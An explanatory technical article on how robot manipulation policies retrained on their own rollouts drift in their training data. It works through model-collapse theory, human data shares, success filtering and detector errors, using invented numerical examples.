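# Distribution drift when robot policies are retrained on their own rollouts

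## How a robot policy comes to train on its own behaviour

Many robots that handle objects run on a *policy*, a learned program that turns camera images and joint readings into actions. Developers usually train the first policy on *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the images and commands as an operator steers the arm through the task by remote control (teleoperation). Once the policy runs the robot by itself, the computer keeps recording, but the commands now come from the policy. Developers often train the next policy on these recordings too.

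The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate an ordinary procedure. The developers of a box-packing robot arm record 1,000 demonstrations, train a policy on them and put the arm to work. Over the following weeks, the arm makes 2,000 attempts with no human at the controls. A recording of one such attempt is called a *rollout*. The developers add the 1,400 rollouts that end with a properly packed box to the dataset, train a second policy on all 2,400 episodes, install it and start again. After one round, more than half of the new policy's training episodes come from the old policy.

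The usual training method is *behaviour cloning*, which treats control as a prediction problem: given what the robot observed, predict the action in the recording. Singh, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement*, give the standard loss, which in slightly simplified notation is

L(θ) = −Σ log π(a | o; θ)

Here π is the policy, θ its adjustable parameters, and the sum runs over every recorded pair of observation o and action a. The loss falls as the policy assigns more probability to the recorded actions. It does not depend on who chose those actions, so unless the developers add a label or a weight, an action from one of the 1,400 rollouts counts as much as one from a skilled operator.

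The same holds for the largest policies now in use, vision-language-action models (VLAs), which act on written instructions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Physical Intelligence, describes the common way to build one, which is to take a model already trained on images and text and adapt it to predict a short run of future robot actions. The model in the report has about five billion parameters and predicts 50 steps at a time. Training still approximately maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded actions.

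### The loop and the choices in it

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, write the procedure as a short general recipe. With their filtering step split in two, it looks like this:

```
Train policy 0 on human demonstrations. Then, for cycle k = 1, 2, ...
1. Collect   run policy k-1 on the robot and record the rollouts
2. Judge     decide whether each rollout achieved its task
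3. Select    keep the rollouts that pass a chosen rule
4. Mix       combine them with demonstrations and, perhaps, older rollouts
5. Retrain   train policy k on the result
```

One pass through the five steps is a *cycle*, and the weighted combination produced in step 4 is the *training mixture*. A *success detector* is the person, hand-written rule or trained model that judges whether a rollout succeeded. The simplest version of the loop, *filtered behaviour cloning*, keeps only the successes and applies behaviour cloning to them together with the demonstrations. In one of Mirchandani and colleagues' real-robot set-ups, the arm had to put a plastic nut on a peg. They collected 50 demonstrations, trained a policy that succeeded about 47% of the time, ran it a little over 200 times to get 100 successes, and trained a new policy on the demonstrations and the successes.

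In step 4, developers can either replace the previous cycle's rollouts with the newest ones, as Mirchandani and colleagues did when they ran several cycles, or keep the old rollouts and add the new ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes the second approach and writes the loop as a union of each new curated batch with everything collected before. At the end of each cycle, the new policy replaces the current one only if it does better in trials on held-out conditions. Replacement and accumulation lead to quite different data mixtures after five cycles, even when the robots, the tasks and the success detector are the same.

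Retraining also requires choosing how to weight demonstrations against rollouts. Pooling all episodes lets the larger source dominate. Sampling half of the training examples from each source prevents this. With 50 demonstrations and 100 rollouts of similar length, each demonstration is then sampled about twice as often as each rollout. Mirchandani and colleagues tried human-to-autonomous ratios of 75–25, 50–50 and 25–75 and judged the effect on success negligible. The three ratios gave success rates of 59%, 58% and 48% in the nut task, and 47%, 55% and 57% in another real task, hanging a roll of tape on a hook. With 100 trials behind each figure, these differences are hard to tell from noise. The results also come from a single cycle, so they don't show how weighting affects success when its effects can build up over repeated cycles.

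Finally, developers can train the new policy from scratch or continue from the last one. Mirchandani and colleagues compared the two on a simulated task, fitting a square nut over a peg, using 50 demonstrations and a growing number of rollouts. They concluded that the methods perform about equally. With 100 rollouts, the success rates were nearly the same (69% from scratch, 68.5% by fine-tuning). With 500, training from scratch appeared to do better (79.5% against 67.5%, from 200 trials each). However, the paper elsewhere gives 43.5% for what looks like the same mixture as the 79.5% one, which is a reason to be cautious about both figures. They trained from scratch in most of their experiments, for simplicity. For a VLA with billions of parameters, starting over in every cycle takes much more compute.

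### Why developers retrain on rollouts

The most obvious reason to train a robot policy on its own behaviour is that demonstrations take so much labour to collect. Teleoperation occupies a robot and a person for every hour of data. *Physical AI* cites DROID, a public dataset for which 50 collectors at 13 institutions gathered 76,000 trajectories over a year. These total 350 hours, or seven hours of recorded motion per collector. A 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI puts the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks at 3,500 hours. A deployed robot, by contrast, produces recordings as it works.

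Demonstrations also contain few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because a skilled operator seldom drops the box or approaches it from a hopeless angle. The policy still ends up in such positions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the resulting extra cost. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visits, and a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. One early error can take the robot somewhere no demonstration covers, where it may keep erring until the task ends. The first error can happen at any of the T steps and can add cost on up to T steps, so the extra cost can reach T²ε.

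If the policy instead has error rate ε on the states *it* visits, the bound drops to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For 100 steps and one error in a thousand, the first bound gives 10 and the second 0.1u. The size of u depends on the task. An expert can correct a crooked grasp in a few steps, which keeps u small. If the robot breaks an egg, the expert can't undo the error, and u may be as large as the number of steps left.

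This partly supports adding rollouts, because they contain the states that the policy visits. But the linear bound requires low error on those states, measured against an expert, and rollouts record the policy's own actions. Filtering for success helps because it keeps recoveries that worked. It also discards the episodes in which the policy got stuck, where it most needed a better example.

Companies also have a commercial reason. If robots earn money while they generate training data, the firm with the best robots collects the most data, improves its robots and extends its lead. The industry calls this a data flywheel. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics start-up Skild, told Understanding AI that getting it started is a "chicken-and-egg problem": a robot must do useful work before anyone deploys it, and reaching that level probably takes a lot of data from elsewhere.

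The 2026 essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* doubts that data from deployed robots improves their policies very quickly. It argues that useful deployments need success rates of roughly 97% to 99.9%, and that the easiest way to reach them is to constrain the task, which means the robot rarely encounters anything new. Its example is a nut-inserting robot at Xiaomi whose success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. Collecting 100 failures takes about 1,000 attempts at the first rate and 5,000 at the second. The argument is strongest for fixed industrial stations. The essay exempts homes, where robots do keep encountering new situations, though it considers remote intervention there a painful way to collect the right data.

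### Who chose the action

"Deployment data" lumps together recordings that do different things to a policy. What matters for behaviour cloning is whose action serves as the target.

| Added data | Who moves the robot | Whose action becomes the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rollout | The policy | The policy's |
| Correction during a rollout | The policy, then a human who takes over | The human's, from the takeover on |
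| Expert relabelling | Mostly the policy | The expert's, for each visited state |

Ross and colleagues proposed relabelling under the name DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In its simplest form, the expert first demonstrates the task and the learner trains on the demonstrations. The learner then acts, and the expert supplies the right action for every state it reached. Those states are added to the dataset with the expert's actions rather than the learner's, the learner trains on the whole dataset, and the process repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) frames the expert's task as the question "Do I agree with the learner's action?" If the answer is no, the expert says what the action should have been.

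The original experiments used two video games, a kart racing game and Super Mario. In Super Mario, the expert was a near-optimal planner that could label any state on request. A person teaching a robot arm can't easily do that. Mirchandani and colleagues note that users find it difficult in practice to give a single correct action at an arbitrary failure state, and that a complete demonstration is often easier.

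Corrections are a practical compromise in which a human watches the robot, takes over when things go wrong, and steers it back. The resulting episode mixes the policy's actions with the human's, so a single label for the whole episode can't show who did what. *Physical AI* recommends storing the policy's original actions alongside the human's changes, with the start and end of each intervention, because a model trained only on the smooth part after takeover may wrongly attribute the human's behaviour to the policy. If the frames before the takeover are kept as imitation targets, they act as pure rollout data and may well contain the mistake that made the human step in.

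Only pure rollouts, then, train the policy to imitate its own choices. Developers can reduce this effect. In π0.7, each training example can include a quality score from 1 to 5, the episode's speed and a label for mistakes. At run time, operators ask for quality 5 and no mistakes, so the model can learn from poor episodes without aiming to match their quality. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which describes training across a fleet of robots, argues against using deployment data purely for imitation. It uses reinforcement learning, where the outcome of an action determines how strongly training favours it. These systems no longer copy their own behaviour automatically, but errors in judging quality or outcomes can still train them towards poor behaviour.

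### From the 2020 experiments to 2026

Singh and colleagues developed an early version of the loop for multi-task robots in 2020. They noticed that a failed attempt at one task may be a successful attempt at another, such as when a robot misses a mug but pushes a plate. A person or an automatic rule marked whether each trial had done anything useful, and software then paired similar trials and added them to the training set as new tasks.

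In June 2023 Google DeepMind announced RoboCat, a single agent for several kinds of robot arm. According to The Decoder, operators recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, and engineers fine-tuned a specialist copy of the agent on them. The copy practised the task about 10,000 times on average, and engineers then trained a new generalist on the demonstrations, the practice data and the older training data. *RoboCat* (2023) reports that, on four test tasks, a generalist trained with self-generated data outperformed one trained directly on the demonstrations.

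By 2026 at least one leading company was using rollouts in the general training of its models. Ai and colleagues report in April 2026 that they "make heavy use of suboptimal robot data", including episodes that earlier models produced during evaluation. Some came from a model that the company had trained with RECAP, a reinforcement-learning method discussed in a later section. A variant of their new model, π0.7, trained without the evaluation episodes did worse on every task in the comparison. Specialist models had already been trained on those tasks with RL, so the result may owe more to the quality of those models than to the use of rollouts in general. Evaluation runs also differ from paid work at a customer's site, and the commercial flywheel, as Understanding AI described it later that year, was still mostly a goal.

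### What drift means

Each cycle changes the data that the next policy learns from. The original demonstrations have a distribution p₀(s, a) over states s and actions a, and the training mixture of cycle k has a distribution pₖ(s, a). *Drift* is the change from p₀ to pₖ.

Drift is easily confused with the problem in Ross and colleagues' bound, where one fixed policy trains on the expert's states and meets different ones when it runs. That mismatch is between training data and use, and it exists even if nobody ever retrains the policy. Drift is a change from one training mixture to another, so it requires at least one retraining cycle. A mismatch at test time in one cycle leads to drift in the next, because when a policy strays into new states, its rollouts add those states to the next mixture.

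The data distribution factors as p(s, a) = p(s) · p(a | s), where p(s) describes which situations occur and p(a | s) describes which actions the data pair with them. DAgger deliberately changes p(s) and leaves p(a | s) to the expert, while pure rollouts can change both. The term "drift" therefore covers both a remedy and a possible source of harm, including the degenerative case that researchers on generative models call model collapse.

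Drift is a change in the training mixture, whether good or bad. The box-packing arm's mixture will drift if its rollouts add recoveries that no operator thought to demonstrate. It will also drift if the policy succeeds only with the boxes it already handled well, and those successes crowd out other examples. Moving the arm to a warehouse with different lighting will cause drift too, whatever the policy does there.

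## How the training mixture changes from cycle to cycle

If developers weight demonstrations and rollouts the same way in every cycle, one equation links each training mixture to the next:

pₖ(s, a) = h · p₀(s, a) + (1 − h) · qₖ₋₁(s, a)

p₀ is the distribution of states and actions in the original demonstrations, and qₖ₋₁ is the distribution in the selected rollouts of policy k − 1, which controls the robot in cycle k. The *human share*, h, is the fraction of frames in the mixture, after weighting, in which a human chose the action. Policy k trains on the mixture pₖ and then produces the rollouts used for qₖ. Any difference between a policy's behavior and its training data enters the next mixture with weight 1 − h.

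*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives nearly the same equation for models that generate text and images, and most of the theory comes from work on those models. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) uses a more general version, which gives the original data one weight and each earlier model's output its own weight. This version covers the three usual ways of building the mixture. Under *full replacement*, the mixture contains only the newest rollouts, so h is zero. Under a *fixed share*, h stays constant. Under *accumulation*, developers keep every batch, so h shrinks as rollouts accumulate unless people continue to provide demonstrations.

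### States and actions move separately

Splitting each distribution into p(s) · p(a | s) gives two recursions. The one for states has the same weights as before:

pₖ(s) = h · p₀(s) + (1 − h) · qₖ₋₁(s)

For actions, the weight depends on the state:

pₖ(a | s) = w(s) · p₀(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) · qₖ₋₁(a | s), with w(s) = h · p₀(s) / pₖ(s)

Here w(s) is the human share of the frames from state s, and it can be far from h. Suppose h = 0.5. If a box lying flat accounts for 2% of demonstration frames and 0.5% of rollout frames, humans chose 80% of the actions in that state. If a box wedged in a corner accounts for 0.1% of demonstration frames and 1.9% of rollout frames, humans chose 5%. In a state that no operator reached, w(s) is zero whatever h is.

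The state distribution determines the mixture's *coverage*, the range of situations in it. This distribution shifts when the policy makes mistakes that people don't make, or when different boxes arrive. It also shifts if the policy is slow, because the weights are based on frame counts. A robot that hovers over a box for ten seconds adds ten times as many hovering frames as an operator who hovers for one.

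The distribution of actions given the state determines the *action spread*, the variety of actions in similar situations. This distribution changes because no policy copies its data exactly. Xie and Hu list three kinds of error that build up over generations, caused by finite samples, models that can't represent the whole distribution, and training that doesn't find the best available model. The spread also depends on how a policy chooses actions from its predictions. A policy that always executes its most probable action loses spread even if its predicted distribution is perfect. Selecting rollouts for success changes both distributions again, as the next section explains.

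### An illustration with grasp angles

The numbers in this example are invented. Operators grip one kind of box at slightly different angles, with a variance of 1 in arbitrary units. Each policy learns the right average angle, but its rollouts have only 0.9 times the standard deviation of its training data, and therefore 0.81 times the variance. Every rollout counts as a success, and the batches are large enough to ignore sampling error.

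Such narrowing is plausible. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variance in generative models partly to standard training objectives, which push a model toward the average of its data. The factor of 0.9 is arbitrary, though, and a real policy might narrow more in some states than in others.

If each cycle's rollouts replace the previous training data, each cycle multiplies the variance of the grasps by 0.81. After k cycles, the variance is 0.81ᵏ times that of the operators' grasps. After ten cycles, the variance is 12% of the operators' and the standard deviation is 35%.

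Now suppose that demonstrations always make up half the mixture. Both halves have the same average angle, so the variance of the mixture is the average of the two variances:

Vₖ = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.81 · Vₖ₋₁ = 0.5 + 0.405 · Vₖ₋₁

With a half-human mixture, the variance of the training data settles at V = 0.5 / (1 − 0.405) = 0.84, and it comes close to that value within three cycles. For any human share h, the variance settles at h / (1 − 0.81(1 − h)), so a 10% share gives 0.37. A policy trained on the settled half-human mixture acts with a lower variance of 0.81 × 0.84 = 0.68.

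Under accumulation, the developers start with one batch of human data and add a batch of rollouts of the same size in every cycle. Before cycle k, the pool holds k batches with an overall variance of Vₖ₋₁, and the new batch has a variance of 0.81Vₖ₋₁. The cycle therefore multiplies the pool's variance by (k + 0.81) / (k + 1).

| | Human share after 10 cycles | Variance after 1 cycle | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
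|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 0% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Half always human | 50% | 0.905 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Accumulation | 9% | 0.905 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Accumulation preserves more variance in the first ten cycles than its 9% human share would suggest. If developers mixed 9% demonstrations with only the newest rollouts, the variance would settle at 0.34. The older batches help because they come from policies that had narrowed less. But they only delay the loss. The variance is still falling after ten cycles, and after 1,000 it is 0.29.

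According to Xie and Hu, researchers generally consider model collapse (the decline of generative models trained on earlier models' output) irreversible. In this example, it can be reversed only if someone kept the demonstrations. If the developers replace the data for ten cycles and then go back to a half-human mixture, the variance rises from 0.12 to 0.55, 0.72 and 0.79 in the next three cycles.

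### Sampling error and systematic loss

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues prove a result about bell curves under full replacement. Each generation draws a finite number of samples from the previous curve and estimates a new mean and covariance from them. A factor λ multiplies the covariance before sampling, so λ = 0.81 corresponds to the narrowing in the grasp example.

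The covariance goes to zero with probability one for every λ up to and including 1. At λ = 1, each estimate of the covariance is right on average, so there is no systematic narrowing. The covariance still shrinks because random errors multiply, so a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original. The mean also drifts randomly. Larger samples slow both effects but don't stop the loss of variance.

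The same researchers found that the two causes of collapse affect images differently. They repeatedly trained diffusion models on handwritten digits produced by the previous generation. With unbiased sampling, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. When they biased the sampling towards typical outputs, the digits stayed realistic, but their variety shrank to roughly one version of each digit. A robot policy that narrowed in the second way could keep packing boxes correctly while using fewer and fewer kinds of grasp.

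The best-known argument that accumulation prevents collapse comes from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. Their theorem concerns linear regression with d input variables and T data points per round. Each fitted model labels the same T inputs, the researchers add fresh noise of variance σ² to the labels, and the next model trains on the result. After n rounds, the test errors are

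replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 variables and 111 points, the error after ten rounds is σ² under replacement and about 0.15σ² under accumulation.

The grasp example turns out differently because its terms, unlike those in that sum, are not squared. Under accumulation, the data from round i make up a fraction 1/i of the pool, so their noise moves the fit by an amount proportional to 1/i. The noise is independent from round to round, so the errors partly cancel and their expected squares add up to a finite total. In the grasp example every policy narrows, so the changes don't cancel. Cycle k removes a fraction 0.19/(k + 1) of the variance, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

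The regression theorem also assumes that every round adds fresh noise of the same size, which keeps the spread constant. It measures error in the average prediction, so it can't be used to detect a loss of variety around that average.

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases in one model of accumulation. The generator samples outputs from a finite set, adds them to its training data and retrains. A *temperature* setting controls the sampling. At temperature 1, the generator samples from its learned probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the outputs that are already likely, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal.

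At temperature 1, the distribution drifts only a finite distance from where it started if training errors average out, and a larger initial dataset reduces the drift. At any temperature below 1, one output almost always comes to dominate the dataset if the learner is accurate. Above 1, some outputs may disappear, and the rest become equally likely. Even a small bias can cause these outcomes, and adding a limited amount of outside data in each round doesn't prevent them.

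Temperature affects a choice between distinct actions more severely than the grasp example might suggest. Suppose operators approach a mug from the left 70% of the time and from the right 30%. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.7, the first policy's rollouts split 77 to 23. After five rounds of replacement, more than 99% of approaches come from the left, even if approaching from the right works just as well.

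Experiments disagree about the effect of accumulating data at low sampling temperatures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Accumulation kept test loss level or lowered it at both temperatures they tried, 0.3 and 1.

In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) tested an older type of language model trained on three novels. Its loss rose by 0.0087 per generation at temperature 0.7, about 90 times as fast as at temperature 1. They also ran a small network that predicts transitions among ten states for 5,000 generations at temperature 0.7. Its transitions became more deterministic even when data accumulated across generations.

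The length of the runs may explain part of the disagreement. The sample stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues print from models trained on accumulating data come from the third to fifth iterations. At the rate Benati and colleagues measured, five generations would add only about 0.04 to the loss, and the growing dataset could hide an increase that small. This is a guess, because the models and texts also differ. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also saw a slow decline in one of their own experiments. When data accumulated, a model that generated faces kept the main variation between people, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

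Benati and colleagues tried to restore the lost variety by adding a second training loss on samples the model generates at a temperature above 1. This kept the ten-state network stable, though its transitions became somewhat more random than the original ones. In a 124-million-parameter language model, the second loss slowed the decline but did not stop it. The robot equivalent would be to train a policy to imitate a wider range of actions than it normally takes, including some that nobody has tried on hardware.

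### What a fixed human share can guarantee

A fixed share of human data works because the same human distribution enters every mixture. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calculates its effect on a language model, assuming unlimited data, perfect training and unbiased sampling. The model predicts the next word from its context, which corresponds to a policy choosing an action from a state. If the human share is h, each cycle multiplies the gap between the model's distribution and the human one by 1 − h. With h = 0.1, the gap halves in about seven cycles.

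The share of human data may even decline over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on don't. With no human data at all, Hardt's model stays where it is rather than collapsing, because it copies itself exactly. The damage in the other results must come from conditions he leaves out, such as finite samples and biased sampling.

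Accumulation also has a drawback in his results, because a large pool loses the operators' bad habits as slowly as it loses their spread. Suppose that the initial dataset has a fault and that new, better demonstrations make up 10% of the data added in each cycle. If the developers keep everything, the gap between the pool and the better demonstrations is proportional to t to the power −0.1 after t cycles, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many cycles as have already passed.

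With the narrowing from the grasp example, a fixed share still leads to a stable mixture, but the variance settles at 0.84 instead of 1. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that grows without limit, so the half-human mixture does not collapse by their definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses it for a model that does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data, which could happen even when the mixture is stable.

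*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews results that appear to conflict. One result guarantees stability if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. In another, collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, derive a condition that shows why accuracy and the real share matter together. They give real data a weight of 1 and synthetic data a weight of λ, so h = 1/(1 + λ). For a single model that trains on its own output, training is stable near a resting point if

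λM / (α + λ(α − Lε)) < 1, with α > Lε

α measures how strongly the real data constrain the model's parameters, and M measures how strongly a change in one model affects the next. ε is the distance between the model's output and the real data, and L measures how much that distance weakens the constraint. If the model fits perfectly (ε = 0) and M equals α, the left side becomes λ/(1 + λ), which equals 1 − h, the same factor as in Hardt's result. Any human share above zero then satisfies the condition.

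An imperfect model requires a larger share of human data. With invented values of α = 1, M = 1.5 and Lε = 0.2, λ must stay below 1.43, so more than 41% of the data must come from humans. The condition is hard to apply in practice because it requires estimating these constants for a policy that may have billions of parameters. It also applies only near a resting point, which Wei and colleagues assume exists.

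These theories treat the human distribution as known, but developers have only a finite set of demonstrations. Alemohammad and colleagues found that when every generation reused a fixed set of real images, quality and diversity still declined, though more slowly than under full replacement. With enough fresh real images in each generation, neither declined. They conclude that fixed data only delay the decline, but they plotted about six generations in the face experiment, which is too few to show whether the decline continues indefinitely or levels off.

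When data from several policies is pooled, a policy can train on the output of others. Wu and colleagues study this kind of arrangement as a network, with arrows showing which models train on which others' output. In one of their examples, a model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own output. The first model collapses despite the stable source, because the second model's errors keep growing and spread to it. Their proofs cover linear regression and a broad family of statistical estimators. If the result carries over to robots, a policy trained on plenty of human data could still degrade if its developer adds rollouts from another policy that trains only on itself.

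### How robot rollouts differ from generated text and images

In the theories above, the model's output *is* the data. A robot rollout also depends on the world. Its probability is a product of three kinds of term:

ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | o₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | o₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The starting situation, including the box on the conveyor and its position, is drawn from ρ. The policy π chooses each action from what the robot observes, and physics determines the next state through P. For a language model, the equivalent of P is trivial because it only adds the chosen word to the text. An image generator produces the whole picture, including any flaws. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on its own pictures, a cross-hatched pattern appeared and grew stronger with each generation.

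A rollout from a physical robot can't contain a physically impossible outcome, such as a box passing through a table, because a camera records the images and the policy doesn't generate them. If the gripper closes beside the box, the recording shows it closing on air. Developers lose this protection if they generate rollouts with a learned video model instead of a robot.

Each cycle therefore collects new samples of how the world responds, but the training targets are still the policy's own actions. If a clumsy grasp happens to work, it enters the dataset with a realistic outcome, and the next policy is trained to imitate it. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) analyses a different kind of loop, in which a person or expert knowledge can correct generated samples before the next model trains on them. Executing a poor command on a robot does not correct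 it, so the command stays in the dataset as it was.

There is a partial exception if developers use the arm's measured movements as targets instead of the commands. Motors and joints never follow a command exactly, so the measured angles have some extra spread. In the full-replacement example, adding a variance of 0.05 in each cycle would stop the variance from falling below 0.05/0.19 ≈ 0.26. This added variance resembles the fresh noise in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem. It would keep the data from narrowing to a single angle, but random motor error is a poor substitute for an operator deliberately choosing another grasp.

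#### From small action errors to new states

Small errors in the actions can add up to large changes in the states. Consider another invented example, in which an arm carries a box along a straight path in 50 steps. A slight bias in the policy pushes the box 1 mm to the left at each step. The policy has also learned from the demonstrations to correct 20% of any offset it sees. The offset e then follows

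eₜ₊₁ = 0.8 · eₜ + 1

and approaches 5 mm. Now suppose that operators never strayed more than 3 mm from the path. The robot passes that limit on the fifth step. If the policy's habit of correcting carries over to larger offsets, the box stays within 5 mm. If the habit stops at 3 mm, the box moves another millimetre to the left at every step and ends about 48 mm from the path. An error that is tiny in any single frame takes the robot well outside the demonstrations, which is the problem behind Ross and colleagues' T²ε bound.

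Both versions widen the next mixture's coverage by adding states that the demonstrations lack. The value of this wider coverage depends on the actions recorded in the new states. At an offset of 5 mm to the left, the policy's leftward bias and its correction to the right cancel, so the recorded command is to move straight ahead. If the box still arrives close enough to count as a success, the next policy learns to stay 5 mm to the left, whereas an operator would probably have steered back.

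The mixture contains no human data at a 5 mm offset (w(s) = 0) to counter this lesson. Hardt's result holds separately for each context, so the gap between policy and operator doesn't shrink at 5 mm, however many demonstrations the mixture contains elsewhere. A neural network may do better, since it can apply what it learned at 2 mm to a 5 mm offset, but it can also apply the new habit at 2 mm.

New states can also bring good data. If the arm knocks a box onto its side and the policy turns the box upright using a skill learned from other tasks, the next policy can learn that recovery. Text generated in a closed loop has no close equivalent, because nothing outside the model responds to what it writes.

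As coverage grows, the total variance of the actions can rise even while the spread of actions within each state shrinks. The total is the average variance within each state plus the variance of the average action between states. Suppose the first part falls from 1 to 0.67, as in ten cycles of accumulation, and new box positions raise the second from 2 to 3. The total then rises from 3 to 3.67, even though the robot handles any particular box in less varied ways.

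## What selection, resets and wear put into the data

In the grasp-angle example, every rollout counted as a success and only the policy changed. In real loops, selecting rollouts for success favours some behaviours over others. The robot, the objects and the people around them also change during collection, so two rollouts of the same policy can record quite different conditions.

### What a success filter favours

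Suppose the box-packing policy has two strategies. Strategy A lifts the box from above and works 90% of the time. Strategy B slides the box to the edge of the table and tips it in, which works 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Operators used each strategy in half of their demonstrations, and each policy copies the shares in its training data exactly. In 1,000 attempts, the policy uses each strategy 500 times, and the filter keeps 450 attempts with A and 300 with B.

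In general, a filter multiplies each behaviour's share p by its success rate r and rescales the results to sum to one:

q(i) = p(i) · r(i) / Σⱼ p(j) · r(j)

The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 per cycle. If the newest successes replace the old training data each cycle, the odds after ten cycles are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and B's share is 1.7%. Selection alone removes B here, because the policies copy their data perfectly, whereas in the earlier example variety disappeared through imperfect copying.

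Demonstrations slow or stop the loss. If they always make up half the mixture, B's share b follows

bₖ = 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.6bₖ₋₁ / (0.9 − 0.3bₖ₋₁)

and settles near 41%. The table adds the case in which developers keep every batch and all batches are the same size.

| | B's share after 1 cycle | After 5 | After 10 | Success rate of the policy trained in cycle 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 40% | 12% | 1.7% | 89% |
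| Half always human | 45% | 41% | 41% | 78% |
| Accumulation | 45% | 36% | 31% | 81% |

All three loops improve on the first policy's 75% success rate, and the one that nearly eliminates B improves the most. Losing B helps if the robot will only ever encounter boxes like these.

Losing B does harm if B suits a rare layout. Suppose all ten cycles use boxes standing in the open, and then a customer starts pushing boxes against a wall, where A never works and B still works 60% of the time. The first policy would pack 30% of these boxes. After ten cycles, the policy packs 1% with full replacement and 24% with a half-human mixture.

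If boxes against the wall appear during collection, the filter can instead reinforce B. Only attempts with B succeed there, so every accepted rollout of that layout shows B, and a policy that can tell the layouts apart will learn to use it. Selection therefore puts B at risk when the layout is too rare to appear among the rollouts, or when the policy applies its habit from common layouts to rare ones.

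Selection also skews the starting positions in the data. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that keeping only successful rollouts biases the data towards states in which the policy already performs well. Suppose half the boxes arrive in the middle of the conveyor, where the policy succeeds 95% of the time, and half near the edge, where it succeeds 50% of the time. Boxes near the edge then make up only 34% of the accepted rollouts.

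This bias doesn't compound like the bias against B, because the conveyor determines where boxes arrive and each cycle starts again from an even split. It grows only if the thinner data make the next policy worse near the edge. If success there drops to 40%, the edge's share of accepted rollouts falls to 30%. Developers can correct the imbalance by collecting a fixed number of successes from each region. This takes about twice as many attempts per success near the edge as in the middle, and it doesn't work in regions where the policy never succeeds.

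### When the success detector is wrong

So far we have assumed that the filter makes no mistakes. Mirchandani and colleagues found it hard to build such a filter for a robot that folds socks in half. They first wrote rules based on the sock's shape and area, which wrongly accepted or rejected around 20% of cases. They then trained an image classifier on the last five images of each episode, using 200 demonstrations and about 700 rollouts that they had labelled by hand. It was still wrong on 10–20% of held-out data.

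A common failure was a Z-fold, where the sock is folded twice, which is hard to see without depth information. Even people found some end states difficult to label. The researchers tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, but awkward cases kept appearing. They eventually switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook. For that task, a simple test of the colour at the hook and whether the gripper had let go was almost never wrong.

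How much a given error rate matters depends on how good the policy is. If a detector is wrong with probability e in both directions and the policy succeeds with probability s, the share of failures among accepted rollouts is

e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)s]

If the success detector mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures (e = 10%) and the policy succeeds 32% of the time, 19% of the accepted rollouts are failures. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, the share is 1.2%. The sock-folding policy succeeded about 30% of the time after training on 250 demonstrations. If its classifier mislabeled 15% of successes and 15% of failures, 29% of the accepted rollouts would have been failures.

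Contamination is therefore worst in the first cycles, when the policy is weakest, and shrinks as the policy improves. This is reassuring only if the detector's errors are random, because random errors weaken selection without reversing it. With e = 10%, the detector accepts 82% of attempts with A and 58% of attempts with B, so the odds of A grow by a factor of 1.41 per cycle instead of 1.5.

A detector that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous. Suppose strategy A is now a Z-fold, an incorrect fold that the robot completes in 90% of its attempts and the detector always accepts. Strategy B is a proper fold, which works 60% of the time. If the robot starts by attempting each equally often, then after ten cycles of full replacement it attempts a proper fold only 1.7% of the time. The measured success rate has risen from 75% to 89%, while the true rate has fallen from 30% to 1%.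 Collecting more rollouts or training a policy that copies its data more faithfully makes this worse.

### Good and bad stretches of one rollout

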